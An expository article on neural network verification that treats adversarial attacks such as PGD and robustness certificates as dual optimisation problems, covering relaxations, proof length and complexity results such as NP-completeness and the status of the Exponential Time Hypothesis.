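# Attacks and certificates as dual problems: neural network verification and its link to adversarial training

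## What an attack shows and what a certificate shows

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set, not just on the inputs someone tested. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. A second copy differs from the original by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, but the classifier labels it a race car, also with more than 99% confidence.

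An engineer worried about adversarial inputs can search for them or try to prove that none exist. The search produces attacks, and a successful proof is called a certificate. The two are dual approaches to the same optimisation problem, and each has led to its own way of training robust networks.

### The verification problem

The quantity to optimise is the margin m(x), which is positive when the system behaves correctly on input x and zero or negative when it fails. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score, so the natural margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes.

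The other ingredient is the allowed set S, meaning the inputs that the adversary may choose from. ("Adversary" is the usual word for whatever does the searching, which in practice is a program.) For images, S is usually a small box around one photograph: all the images in which no pixel has moved by more than some amount ε. Mathematicians call this box an ℓ∞ ball. The verification problem is to find

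p* = the minimum of m(x) over all x in S.

If p* is positive, no allowed input makes the network fail, but if it is zero or negative, at least one does. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness this way. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the same problem with the signs flipped, maximizing the violation of a property instead of minimizing the margin.

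Small boxes are popular because people agree on the correct label inside them. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that human observers accept that everything inside a small enough ball deserves the same label. They also call the choice somewhat arbitrary and conservative, since the full set of images that still show a sloth is presumably larger and much less regular in shape. A result about the ball around one photograph also does not cover photographs that nobody thought to list. Computing p* therefore answers a narrow question, which somebody must first write down as a specification, a formal statement of which input-output pairs count as failures.

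### A network small enough to solve by hand

Most networks in this literature alternate linear steps with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A unit is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these states, the network is a linear function, which is easy to minimise, so the difficulty comes from the switching.

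Take a network with two such units. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the allowed set is a square. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

and its margin is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

The unit h1 can reach 2 at the corner (1, 1), and h2 can reach 2 at the corner (1, −1). They cannot both reach 2 at once, because x2 would have to be both 1 and −1. We can find the largest possible sum by checking the four combinations of active and inactive units.

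| Active units | Margin | The same margin, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 + 2(1 − x1) |
| h1 only | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 + (1 − x1) + (1 − x2) |
| h2 only | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 + (1 − x1) + (1 + x2) |
| neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Inside the square, every bracket in the right-hand column is zero or more, so the margin is at least 0.5 in all four rows. Equivalently, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. The margin equals 0.5 along the whole edge where x1 = 1, so p* is exactly 0.5 and the network is safe.

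### Attacks bound the margin from above

The number of combinations doubles with every unit, so for networks of realistic size people usually start by searching for an attack, which is an allowed input with a low margin. Since p* is the minimum of m over S, it is at most m(x) for every x in S. Every attack, even a weak one, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Start at a random point in S and compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. Then move each coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the margin. If the new point lies outside S, replace it with the nearest point inside, which is the projection.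 Then repeat:

next x = projection onto S of ( x − α · sign(gradient of m at x) ).

Mądry and colleagues climb the network's training loss where this version descends the margin, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

On the small network, an attack that starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step of 0.5 finds the worst case in two steps. At the starting point, both units are active and the margin is 2.1. The gradient of the margin is −2 in x1 and 0 in x2, so only x1 changes. The first step moves the point to (0.7, 0.1), where the margin is 1.1. The second step overshoots to (1.2, 0.1), and the projection brings the point back to (1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.5.

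If PGD starts at (−0.8, 0.1), both units are inactive, so the margin is flat at 2.5, the gradient is zero and the point never moves. The same happens in a quarter of the square, so PGD from a single random start will, one time in four, give a worst-case margin of 2.5 when the true value is 0.5. With ten independent starts, the chance that all of them get stuck is about one in a million, which is why practitioners restart PGD many times.

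Restarts also help on real networks, although nobody knows the right answer there in advance. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks in general would do no better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

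Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers deliberately planted failures that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verification tools that wrongly declare a network safe. A failed attack alone therefore cannot show whether the network is robust or the attack is weak.

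### Certificates bound it from below

A certificate is a checkable object proving that m(x) is at least some value d for every x in S. The right-hand column of the table is one, with d = 0.5. A reader can check it by multiplying out the brackets, confirming that the result matches the middle column, and confirming that no bracket can be negative. The coefficients in front of the brackets (2 in the top row, 1 and 1 in the next) are dual variables, which are multipliers each attached to one constraint on the adversary, such as x1 ≤ 1. Finding good multipliers can take a lot of work, even though checking them takes only arithmetic.

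If m(x) is at least d for every allowed input, then the minimum is at least d as well. Put this together with the bound from attacks and the result is

d ≤ p* ≤ m(x), for every valid certificate and every attack.

In optimisation terms, this is weak duality. The adversary's search for the lowest margin is the primal problem, and the search for the highest provable d is the dual problem.

Both searches are practical largely because neither has to finish. Dvijotham and colleagues attach a multiplier to every equation that links one layer of a network to the next. They then let the adversary violate the equations, but add to the objective a term proportional to each violation. A real run of the network violates no equation, so the added terms are zero and the objective equals the run's true margin. The adversary can still choose any such run, so in the sign convention used here the new minimum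 cannot be above p*, whatever the multipliers are. Bad multipliers give a low bound that is still valid, so one can stop the computation at any time and keep the current bound. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, do not search for the best multipliers. They use a fixed formula instead and get a valid bound from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

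Weak duality requires the attack and the certificate to concern the same set. Earlier editions of the verification competition had trouble with this requirement because the organisers, to allow for rounding errors, accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the allowed set for attacks but not for proofs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could in principle count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly, and one that meets the output constraints only within a tolerance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

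The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the primal/dual framing in general form in a February 2018 blog post, where he treated each proof system as a way of giving the adversary extra moves. He wrote as an outsider to verification and claimed no new techniques. Verification researchers arrived at duality independently at about the same time. Wong and Kolter first circulated their paper in November 2017, and Dvijotham and colleagues followed in March 2018. By 2019, Salman and colleagues had sorted the field's methods into a "primal view" and a "dual view".

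### Failure found, safety proved, or neither

A verification attempt can end in three ways. If some attack has a margin of zero or less, the network fails on an allowed input. If some certificate has d above zero, the network is safe on all of S. If the best attack found has a positive margin and the best certificate found has d at or below zero, the attempt is inconclusive.

The open case can arise even when the network is safe. If we bound the two units of the small network separately, each is at most 2, so m is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This proof is correct, but with an attack at 0.5 and a certificate at −1.5, a verifier would still have to return "unknown". Dvijotham and colleagues describe their method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one.

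The 2026 competition shows roughly how often each outcome occurs. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. On the main track's 3,373 problems, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs, leaving about 6% without a correct answer. The organisers marked one of its results as wrong. Some networks are considerably harder. In preparing one benchmark, Kaulen gave the same tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them (about 5%), and on 14.33% of the questions about the hardest classifier.

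The counterexamples in these totals deserve more trust than the proofs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, and the organisers did. They did not require certificates for the proofs, and name this only as a longer-term goal. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a failure had to produce the counterexample, so a verdict of "safe" stood unless another tool found one. Verifiers are complicated programs that usually work in rounded arithmetic, and they contain bugs. For this reason, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for certificates that a relatively simple program can check, so that only the checker has to be right.

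### Two ways for a certificate to be smaller

Certificates of this kind can be enormous, so researchers want shorter ones. A certificate's size is the length of its proof, and its tightness is how close its bound d comes to the true worst-case margin p*. The four-row table for the small network is perfectly tight. The argument that each unit is at most 2 takes only one line, but its bound is lower by 2.

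Sometimes a proof can be made smaller without any loss of tightness. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) studied proofs from a verifier called Marabou. These proofs split the problem into cases, much as the table does, and contain a vector of multipliers for each case and each intermediate lemma. For a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, the average proof contained about 302,000 vectors. Isac and colleagues deleted the lemmas that no later step used, and then some that later steps used but did not need, without changing the theorem proved. This reduced the average proof to about 53,000 vectors and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8.

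Such savings have a limit, past which a shorter proof has to prove less. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off on a toy problem. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. These bounds apply to the average over all inputs, not the worst one, but they can be compared with the true accuracy, which is known. Running a model on every possible input takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses the model's internal structure to avoid most of that work needs about 2^25 operations and guarantees 95.31%. An even shorter proof needs about 2^21 and guarantees 70.2%. Cutting the computation by a factor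 of roughly four million therefore lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, while cutting it by a further factor of sixteen lowered it by another twenty-five.

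## Why the exact certificate is long, and how a freer adversary shortens it

The shorter transformer proofs lost some tightness. Every verification problem has an exact certificate that can be written down mechanically, but it is long. The usual way to shorten it is to let the adversary violate some of the network's constraints.

### The exact dual is a list of every input

Suppose that S is finite, as it is for digital images. Instead of a single input, let the adversary choose a probability distribution over S, which gives each input x some probability μ(x). The adversary now wants the lowest average margin:

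minimise the sum of μ(x) · m(x) over all x in S, where the μ(x) add up to 1 and none is negative.

The extra freedom gains the adversary nothing, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. The minimum is still p*. But the problem is now linear in μ, however complicated the network behind m may be, and every linear program has a dual. This one is

maximise t, where t ≤ m(x) for every x in S.

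Here t is the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier on each constraint μ(x) ≥ 0 is m(x) − t, the amount by which that input's margin exceeds the claimed bound. The best t is p*, so the certificate is tight. But to check it, a reader has to confirm for each input in turn that m(x) − t is not negative, so the proof has to list every input.

A 32×32-pixel colour image has 3,072 brightness values. If each may move by up to two steps in either direction, each has five possible values, and the list has 5^3072 lines, a number with more than 2,100 digits. If S is a continuous box, the list is infinite. The four-row table for the small network was much shorter because each row covered all the inputs that share a pattern of active units.

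### Lifting a constraint removes a multiplier

Now take a general linear program. The adversary chooses a vector z to minimise c·z, subject to r constraints of the form a_i·z ≥ b_i. A certificate is a list of r multipliers λ_i, none of them negative, for which λ_1·a_1 + … + λ_r·a_r = c. Every z that obeys the constraints then satisfies

c·z = the sum of λ_i (a_i·z) ≥ the sum of λ_i·b_i,

and the right-hand side is the certified bound. The vectors that Isac and colleagues counted in Marabou's proofs are certificates of this type, with one entry for each linear equation in the problem.

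Suppose we remove constraint j, so that the adversary may violate it. The adversary keeps all its earlier options, so the minimum can fall but cannot rise. Removing the constraint also removes λ_j from the certificate, which is equivalent to fixing it at zero. Any certificate for the new problem is therefore also a certificate for the old one, with a zero in position j. Since there are now fewer certificates to choose from, the best provable bound can only get worse or stay the same. It stays the same exactly when some optimal certificate for the old problem already had λ_j = 0, which means the same bound could be proved without constraint j.

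An adversary's action space is the set of things it may choose from. A relaxation is a problem whose action space contains every real attack and more, but is easier to search. Anything the adversary can choose in a relaxation is a relaxed attack, whether or not a real input produces it. For instance, sum-of-squares certificates start from the distribution μ and drop most of the constraints that make it a distribution, so the adversary chooses a "pseudodistribution" instead.

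The weak proof for the small network fits this description. A real adversary picks x1 and x2, and the network determines h1 and h2. If we lift the equations that tie the two units to the input and keep only h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, the certificate has two multipliers, both equal to 1:

2.5 − h1 − h2 = −1.5 + 1·(2 − h1) + 1·(2 − h2).

The relaxed attack h1 = h2 = 2 has a margin of −1.5, and no input produces it. If we replaced the two constraints with the single constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the certificate would need only one multiplier and would give the exact bound of 0.5. But we would first have to prove that h1 + h2 ≤ 2 holds for every real input, which took the four-row table in the previous section. A relaxation is valid only if it contains all the real attacks, so the work of proving this is part of the work of producing the certificate. Linear relaxations of larger networks take little computation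 mainly because they derive their inequalities one unit at a time.

### Adding more inputs makes the list longer

Enlarging the action space does not always shorten the certificate. Suppose each brightness value in the small image can move by four steps instead of two. A certificate for this larger box is also valid for the smaller one, but each value now has nine options, so the list grows to a number of lines with more than 2,900 digits, and this longer proof gives a weaker bound. In the linear program, each new input adds a variable for the adversary and therefore a line to check, while removing a constraint removes a multiplier.

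The larger set has to have a simpler description. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 100 switches plus a constant, and each switch is either 0 or 1. There are 2^100 settings, about 10^30. If the adversary may also set a switch anywhere between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many settings, but 200 inequalities (two per switch) describe them all, and a certificate needs at most 200 multipliers. This relaxation doesn't change the minimum margin, because a weighted sum always reaches its minimum at a setting where every switch is 0 or 1. When the margin is not linear, the relaxation usually lowers the minimum.

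### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The pigeonhole principle shows how much the length of a certificate depends on how the problem is described. Eleven pigeons cannot occupy ten holes without two of them sharing. An attack here would be an arrangement with no sharing. Each pigeon has ten options, so there are 10^11 arrangements, and the exact certificate lists a collision in every one. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 28 hours. With 51 pigeons and 50 holes, there are more than 10^86 arrangements, far too many to check.

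Let x(p, h) be 1 if pigeon p is in hole h and 0 otherwise. An attack has to satisfy 21 inequalities:

- for each of the 11 pigeons, x(p, 1) + … + x(p, 10) ≥ 1, so the pigeon is somewhere;
- for each of the 10 holes, x(1, h) + … + x(11, h) ≤ 1, so the hole is not shared.

Now suppose the adversary can split a pigeon, putting one third in one hole and two thirds in another. Adding the pigeon inequalities shows that the x(p, h) sum to at least 11, and adding the hole inequalities shows that they sum to at most 10. Any attack would therefore imply 11 ≤ 10, and the certificate is just 21 multipliers, each equal to 1. For 51 pigeons, it is 101 multipliers. Allowing fractions doesn't help the adversary because the argument never assumes that pigeons are whole.

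The second rule can also be written pair by pair, requiring x(p, h) + x(q, h) ≤ 1 for each hole h and each pair of pigeons p and q. This gives 550 inequalities instead of ten. The two versions are equivalent for whole pigeons, but the pairwise version is much weaker for fractional ones. If the adversary sets every x(p, h) to 1/10, each pigeon adds up to exactly 1 and each pair in a hole adds up to 1/5, so all the constraints hold. Yet each hole holds 1.1 pigeons, which no inequality about two pigeons can rule out. Neither version allows a real attack, but only the relaxation with ten inequalities proves this.

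In propositional logic, the principle is also written pairwise, with clauses such as "pigeon 3 is not in hole 5, or pigeon 4 is not in hole 5". Resolution is a proof system for such clauses, and its only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes. This matters in practice because the basic search in modern logic solvers amounts to building a resolution proof.

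Cutting planes is a proof system for inequalities between whole numbers, and Hirsch (2026), in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems*, gives short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in it. One may add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide and round. Take three pigeons a, b and c and one hole. The pairwise constraints are

a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1.

Adding them gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, so a + b + c ≤ 1.5. Since a, b and c are whole numbers, their sum is too, and we can round down to a + b + c ≤ 1. Similar steps add the remaining pigeons one at a time. Going from pairs to all eleven takes nine roundings per hole, or 90 in total, and the 21-inequality argument then finishes the proof.

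Each rounding removes some of the adversary's relaxed attacks. For example, a = b = c = 1/2 satisfies all three pairwise constraints but not the rounded one. No real attack is lost, because real attacks use only whole numbers. Neural network verifiers use the same idea. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods among the components of α,β-CROWN, which uses them to tighten its bounds. However, some other formulas have no short cutting-plane proofs either. Haken noted that extended resolution, which adds the ability to introduce new variables as abbreviations, also has polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

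### First-order logic and attacks in unintended models

The same tradeoff appears in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements with "for all" and "there exists". Christiano observed that if certificates are first-order proofs, the adversary has to find a model of the axioms that contains an attack. A model is any collection of objects for which all the axioms are true. The axioms usually have one intended model but may have others, and the adversary can use any of them.

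Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem in 1929. It states that a statement has a proof from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them. So either "no attack exists" has a proof, or some model of the axioms contains an attack. The adversary may therefore look for attacks in all the models, including those that nobody had in mind when writing the axioms.

If the domain is finite, this freedom doesn't help the adversary, because the axioms can list every object and state that there are no others, which makes every model a copy of the intended one. The proof may still be as long as the list, since the theorem only concerns whether a proof exists, not its length. If the domain is infinite, first-order axioms always have other models, and some of these may contain attacks that the real system does not.

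A counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at every step, and fails if it ever reads 7. Suppose the axioms give the starting value and the step, and also require that there is a first moment, that every moment has a next one, that no two moments share the same next one, and that every moment except the first comes directly after another. In the intended model the counter reads 0, 2, 4 and so on, and never fails. But the axioms also allow a second chain of moments alongside the first, with no beginning or end, on which the counter reads …, 3, 5, 7, 9, …. This chain breaks no axiom, because every moment on it has a next and a previous one, so the axioms cannot prove the counter safe.

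### Invariants

The axioms lack induction. To supply it, a verifier looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set I of states such that the starting state is in I, every step from a state in I leads to a state in I, and no failing state is in I. Together these properties prove safety for all time, whereas a list of the states the counter reaches would never end.

An adversary normally has to find a run from the start to a failure. Against a proposed invariant I, it only needs a state in I whose next step leaves I, even if the system can never reach that state. If I is the set of all whole numbers except 7, the adversary can choose 5, which is in the set and leads to 7. The counter never reads 5, so this is a relaxed attack, and it comes from the second chain of moments. The set of even numbers works because zero is even, an even number plus 2 is even, and 7 is odd. This set still contains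 states that the counter never reaches, such as −4, but none of them breaks the induction.

Barrier certificates serve the same purpose for systems that move continuously, such as a vehicle or a pendulum. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative wherever the system may start, positive wherever it would be unsafe, and never increasing as the system moves. The relaxed attack is any state, reachable or not, at which B increases.

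An invariant can be short to write but slow to check, because its middle condition covers every state in I. A Lyapunov function, a close relative of an invariant, must decrease along every path, which shows that the system settles down. *Hyperlyve* (2026) argues that when a ReLU network computes this function, checking that it decreases is as hard as proving an ordinary safety property of such a network. The argument builds on an older result about quadratic functions.

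Some safe systems have no certificate at all. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks only four units wide that take their own output as their next input. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can compute the worst-case output to within a fixed error below 1/4. But if every true bound had a proof, an algorithm could do this by searching for attacks over longer and longer runs while also searching through longer and longer proofs, stopping once the best attack and the best certified bound were within that error of each other. So for every sound proof system, some of these networks have worst cases that it cannot certify even approximately.

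### Finding an attack is NP-complete

The answer for a single pass through a network can always be computed, and the only question is how long that takes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the claim in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

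Part of proving that the problem is NP-complete is showing that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the failing input itself as that proof, but did not show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly find a failing input with a bounded number of digits.

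The other half translates 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues used a component meant to force each network input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value in between. In their own version, a formula with n variables and k clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and the output

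(the sum of |x_i − 1/2| over all variables) − (the sum of ReLU(1 − s_j) over all clauses).

Here s_j adds up the three entries of clause j, counting a negated variable as 1 − x. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, so the network has 2n + k ReLUs. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for each unsatisfied clause. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. If the margin is n/2 minus the output, the network is safe exactly when the formula has no solution.

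Every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely an attack. If every safe network also had a certificate of length polynomial in the network's size, which a computer could check in polynomial time, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof too. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

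Certificates can remain long when a loose bound is enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer, it is NP-hard to distinguish a minimum of zero from one that grows in proportion to the number of clauses in the underlying formula. Unless NP equals coNP, any relaxation with short certificates therefore fails to certify some networks that are safe by a wide margin.

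These statements cover the worst case over all networks, and many actual networks are easier to verify. Each aircraft network from the previous section has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns of active units. Katz and colleagues' verifier still proved several properties of these networks because it didn't have to split most of the units into cases.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

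Christiano called the dual exponentially large and, relatedly, the adversary's problem exponentially hard. The claim about size refers to the length of the list and still holds, but exponential hardness does not follow from NP-completeness, which is also compatible with running times far below exponential. Researchers usually base such hardness claims on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

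The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster algorithm, and both companies released machine-checked proofs. The running time of OpenAI's, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is polynomial in the size of the formula times

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to defeat every constant c.

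Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, describes OpenAI's as deterministic too. (ETH in its original form was about deterministic algorithms, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out.) When a deterministic algorithm reports that a formula has no solution, the record of its run is a certificate, because anyone can repeat the steps and the machine-checked proof guarantees that the method is correct. A randomised algorithm that might have missed a solution by chance would not provide such a certificate. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a certificate whose length grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

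That is still far longer than polynomial, so whether NP equals coNP remains open. Haken's theorem also still holds, because it concerns only one proof system, resolution, and doesn't assume ETH. For some other families of formulas, the shortest resolution proofs are exponential in the full length of the formula. On those families, the new algorithms must use steps that resolution could only simulate with exponentially long proofs.

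None of this makes solvers faster. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the "grid" type it studies would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a faster one for networks. Sälzer and Lange translate formulas into networks, but benefiting from the new algorithm would require translating networks into formulas without adding many variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* notes that the algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because writing it as 3-SAT takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) runs into the same obstacle with graph problems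 whose natural encoding needs about n log n variables, which is already too many. ReLU networks look no more promising, because each unit's value has many binary digits and a direct encoding needs variables for all of them.

The refutation does remove support from some claims about verification. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that, under ETH, enumerating all the linear pieces of a ReLU network is essentially the best possible method. That may still be true, but their proof no longer establishes it. Enumeration takes time polynomial in the network's size, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs, d. They also showed, without assuming ETH, that no algorithm can avoid such growth unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] coincide, which most theorists doubt.

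Much of the rest can be recovered from an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to it and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not nearly fast enough to violate this. A similar lower bound follows for any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without much growth in size, and Sälzer and Lange's networks have only 2n + k ReLUs. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can verify all networks with N ReLUs in time 2^(N^c) for any fixed c < 1, even with an extra factor polynomial in the size of the network.

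## Linear relaxations of a neural network and their duals

Exact verification can take too long, so verifiers usually start with a relaxation they can solve quickly. The standard relaxation is a linear program that keeps the network's linear steps exact and relaxes each ReLU separately.

### Bounding the input of each unit

Let z be the input to a ReLU and h = max(z, 0) its output. The first step is to find, for each unit, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z over all allowed inputs to the network. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the unit is already linear, so only units with l < 0 < u, called unstable, need a relaxation.

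The fastest way to get these bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the h's. The lower bound on this sum uses the lowest possible h wherever the weight is positive and the highest possible h wherever it is negative. The upper bound does the reverse. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives the range of the neuron's output, and the calculation repeats at the next layer. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

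IBP computes the worst case for each neuron separately, as Roth explains in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021). The relaxed adversary can therefore use a different input for each neuron. In the small network from the first section, where the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2, both z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2. IBP allows h1 = h2 = 2, which is the relaxed attack from the previous section and gives a margin of −1.5.

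### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Between l and u, the graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing this line, its convex envelope, is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities describe it:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the real network, the point (z, h) always lies on the bent line, but the relaxed adversary may choose any point in the triangle. The possible error is largest at z = 0, where the real network outputs 0 and the adversary can choose any h up to −ul/(u − l). If l = −2 and u = 2, the error can reach 1. Halving both bounds would halve this error and cut the area of the triangle to a quarter, so it is worth finding tight bounds first.

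After this replacement, every constraint on the adversary is linear. The inputs lie in a box, each z is a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, and each unstable unit satisfies its three inequalities. Minimising the margin is therefore a linear program.

On the small network, the upper sides of the two triangles are h1 ≤ 1 + z1/2 and h2 ≤ 1 + z2/2. Adding them gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 2 + x1 ≤ 3,

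so the margin is at least −0.5. The adversary can reach this value at x = (1, 0). There the network computes h = (1, 1), which has a margin of 0.5, but the triangles also allow h = (1.5, 1.5).

Christiano described the adversary in such proofs as looking for an attack on an "extrapolation of the model". The network defines h only on the bent line, and the relaxation extends it to the whole triangle.

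The linear program is tighter than IBP here, but still fails to prove that the network is safe. A verifier can be less precise when the true worst-case margin is larger. For example, if the margin were 3.5 − h1 − h2, the true worst case would be 1.5, and the linear program would prove safety with a bound of 0.5, while IBP would still fail with a bound of −0.5.

### Why any feasible multipliers give a certificate

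The proof of the −0.5 bound can also take the form of a list of multipliers:

2.5 − h1 − h2 = −0.5 + 1·(1 + z1/2 − h1) + 1·(1 + z2/2 − h2) + 1·(1 − x1).

The two sides are equal once we substitute x1 + x2 for z1 and x1 − x2 for z2, and no bracket can be negative.

For a general network, write each inequality of the linear program as s_i ≥ 0 and each equation as e_j = 0. Give every inequality a multiplier λ_i that is zero or more, and every equation a multiplier μ_j of either sign. The Lagrangian dual function is

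g(λ, μ) = the minimum of ( m − the sum of λ_i·s_i − the sum of μ_j·e_j ),

where the adversary may now choose any real numbers for the x's, z's and h's. The subtracted terms are zero or more at every point that the linear program allows, so by the same weak duality argument as in the first section, g(λ, μ) never exceeds p*, whatever the multipliers are.

Some choices of multipliers are useless because the expression in brackets is linear, and a linear function of unrestricted numbers has no minimum unless all its coefficients are zero. For example, if we change the first multiplier above from 1 to 1.1, a term 0.1·h1 remains, which the adversary can make arbitrarily negative, so the bound is minus infinity. Multipliers are feasible if everything cancels except a constant, and that constant is the certified bound. There is a simpler way to make the terms cancel in a network with thousands of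 units than running an optimisation program.

### A certificate from one backward pass

The simpler way is to start from the output and remove the units layer by layer. If the margin, as rewritten so far, contains the term a·h for some unit, we replace h with a linear function of z that cannot raise the margin. When a is negative, a larger h lowers the margin, so we use the upper side of the triangle. When a is positive, a smaller h lowers the margin, so we use a lower bound h ≥ αz. Any slope α from 0 to 1 works, because this bound is a weighted average of the two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

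| Unit | Coefficient of z after the replacement | Constant added |
|---|---|---|
| always active | a | 0 |
| always inactive | 0 | 0 |
| unstable, a negative | a·u/(u − l) | −a·u·l/(u − l) |
| unstable, a positive | a·α | 0 |

Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so we can substitute that sum and repeat the step for each earlier layer until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of this function over a box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

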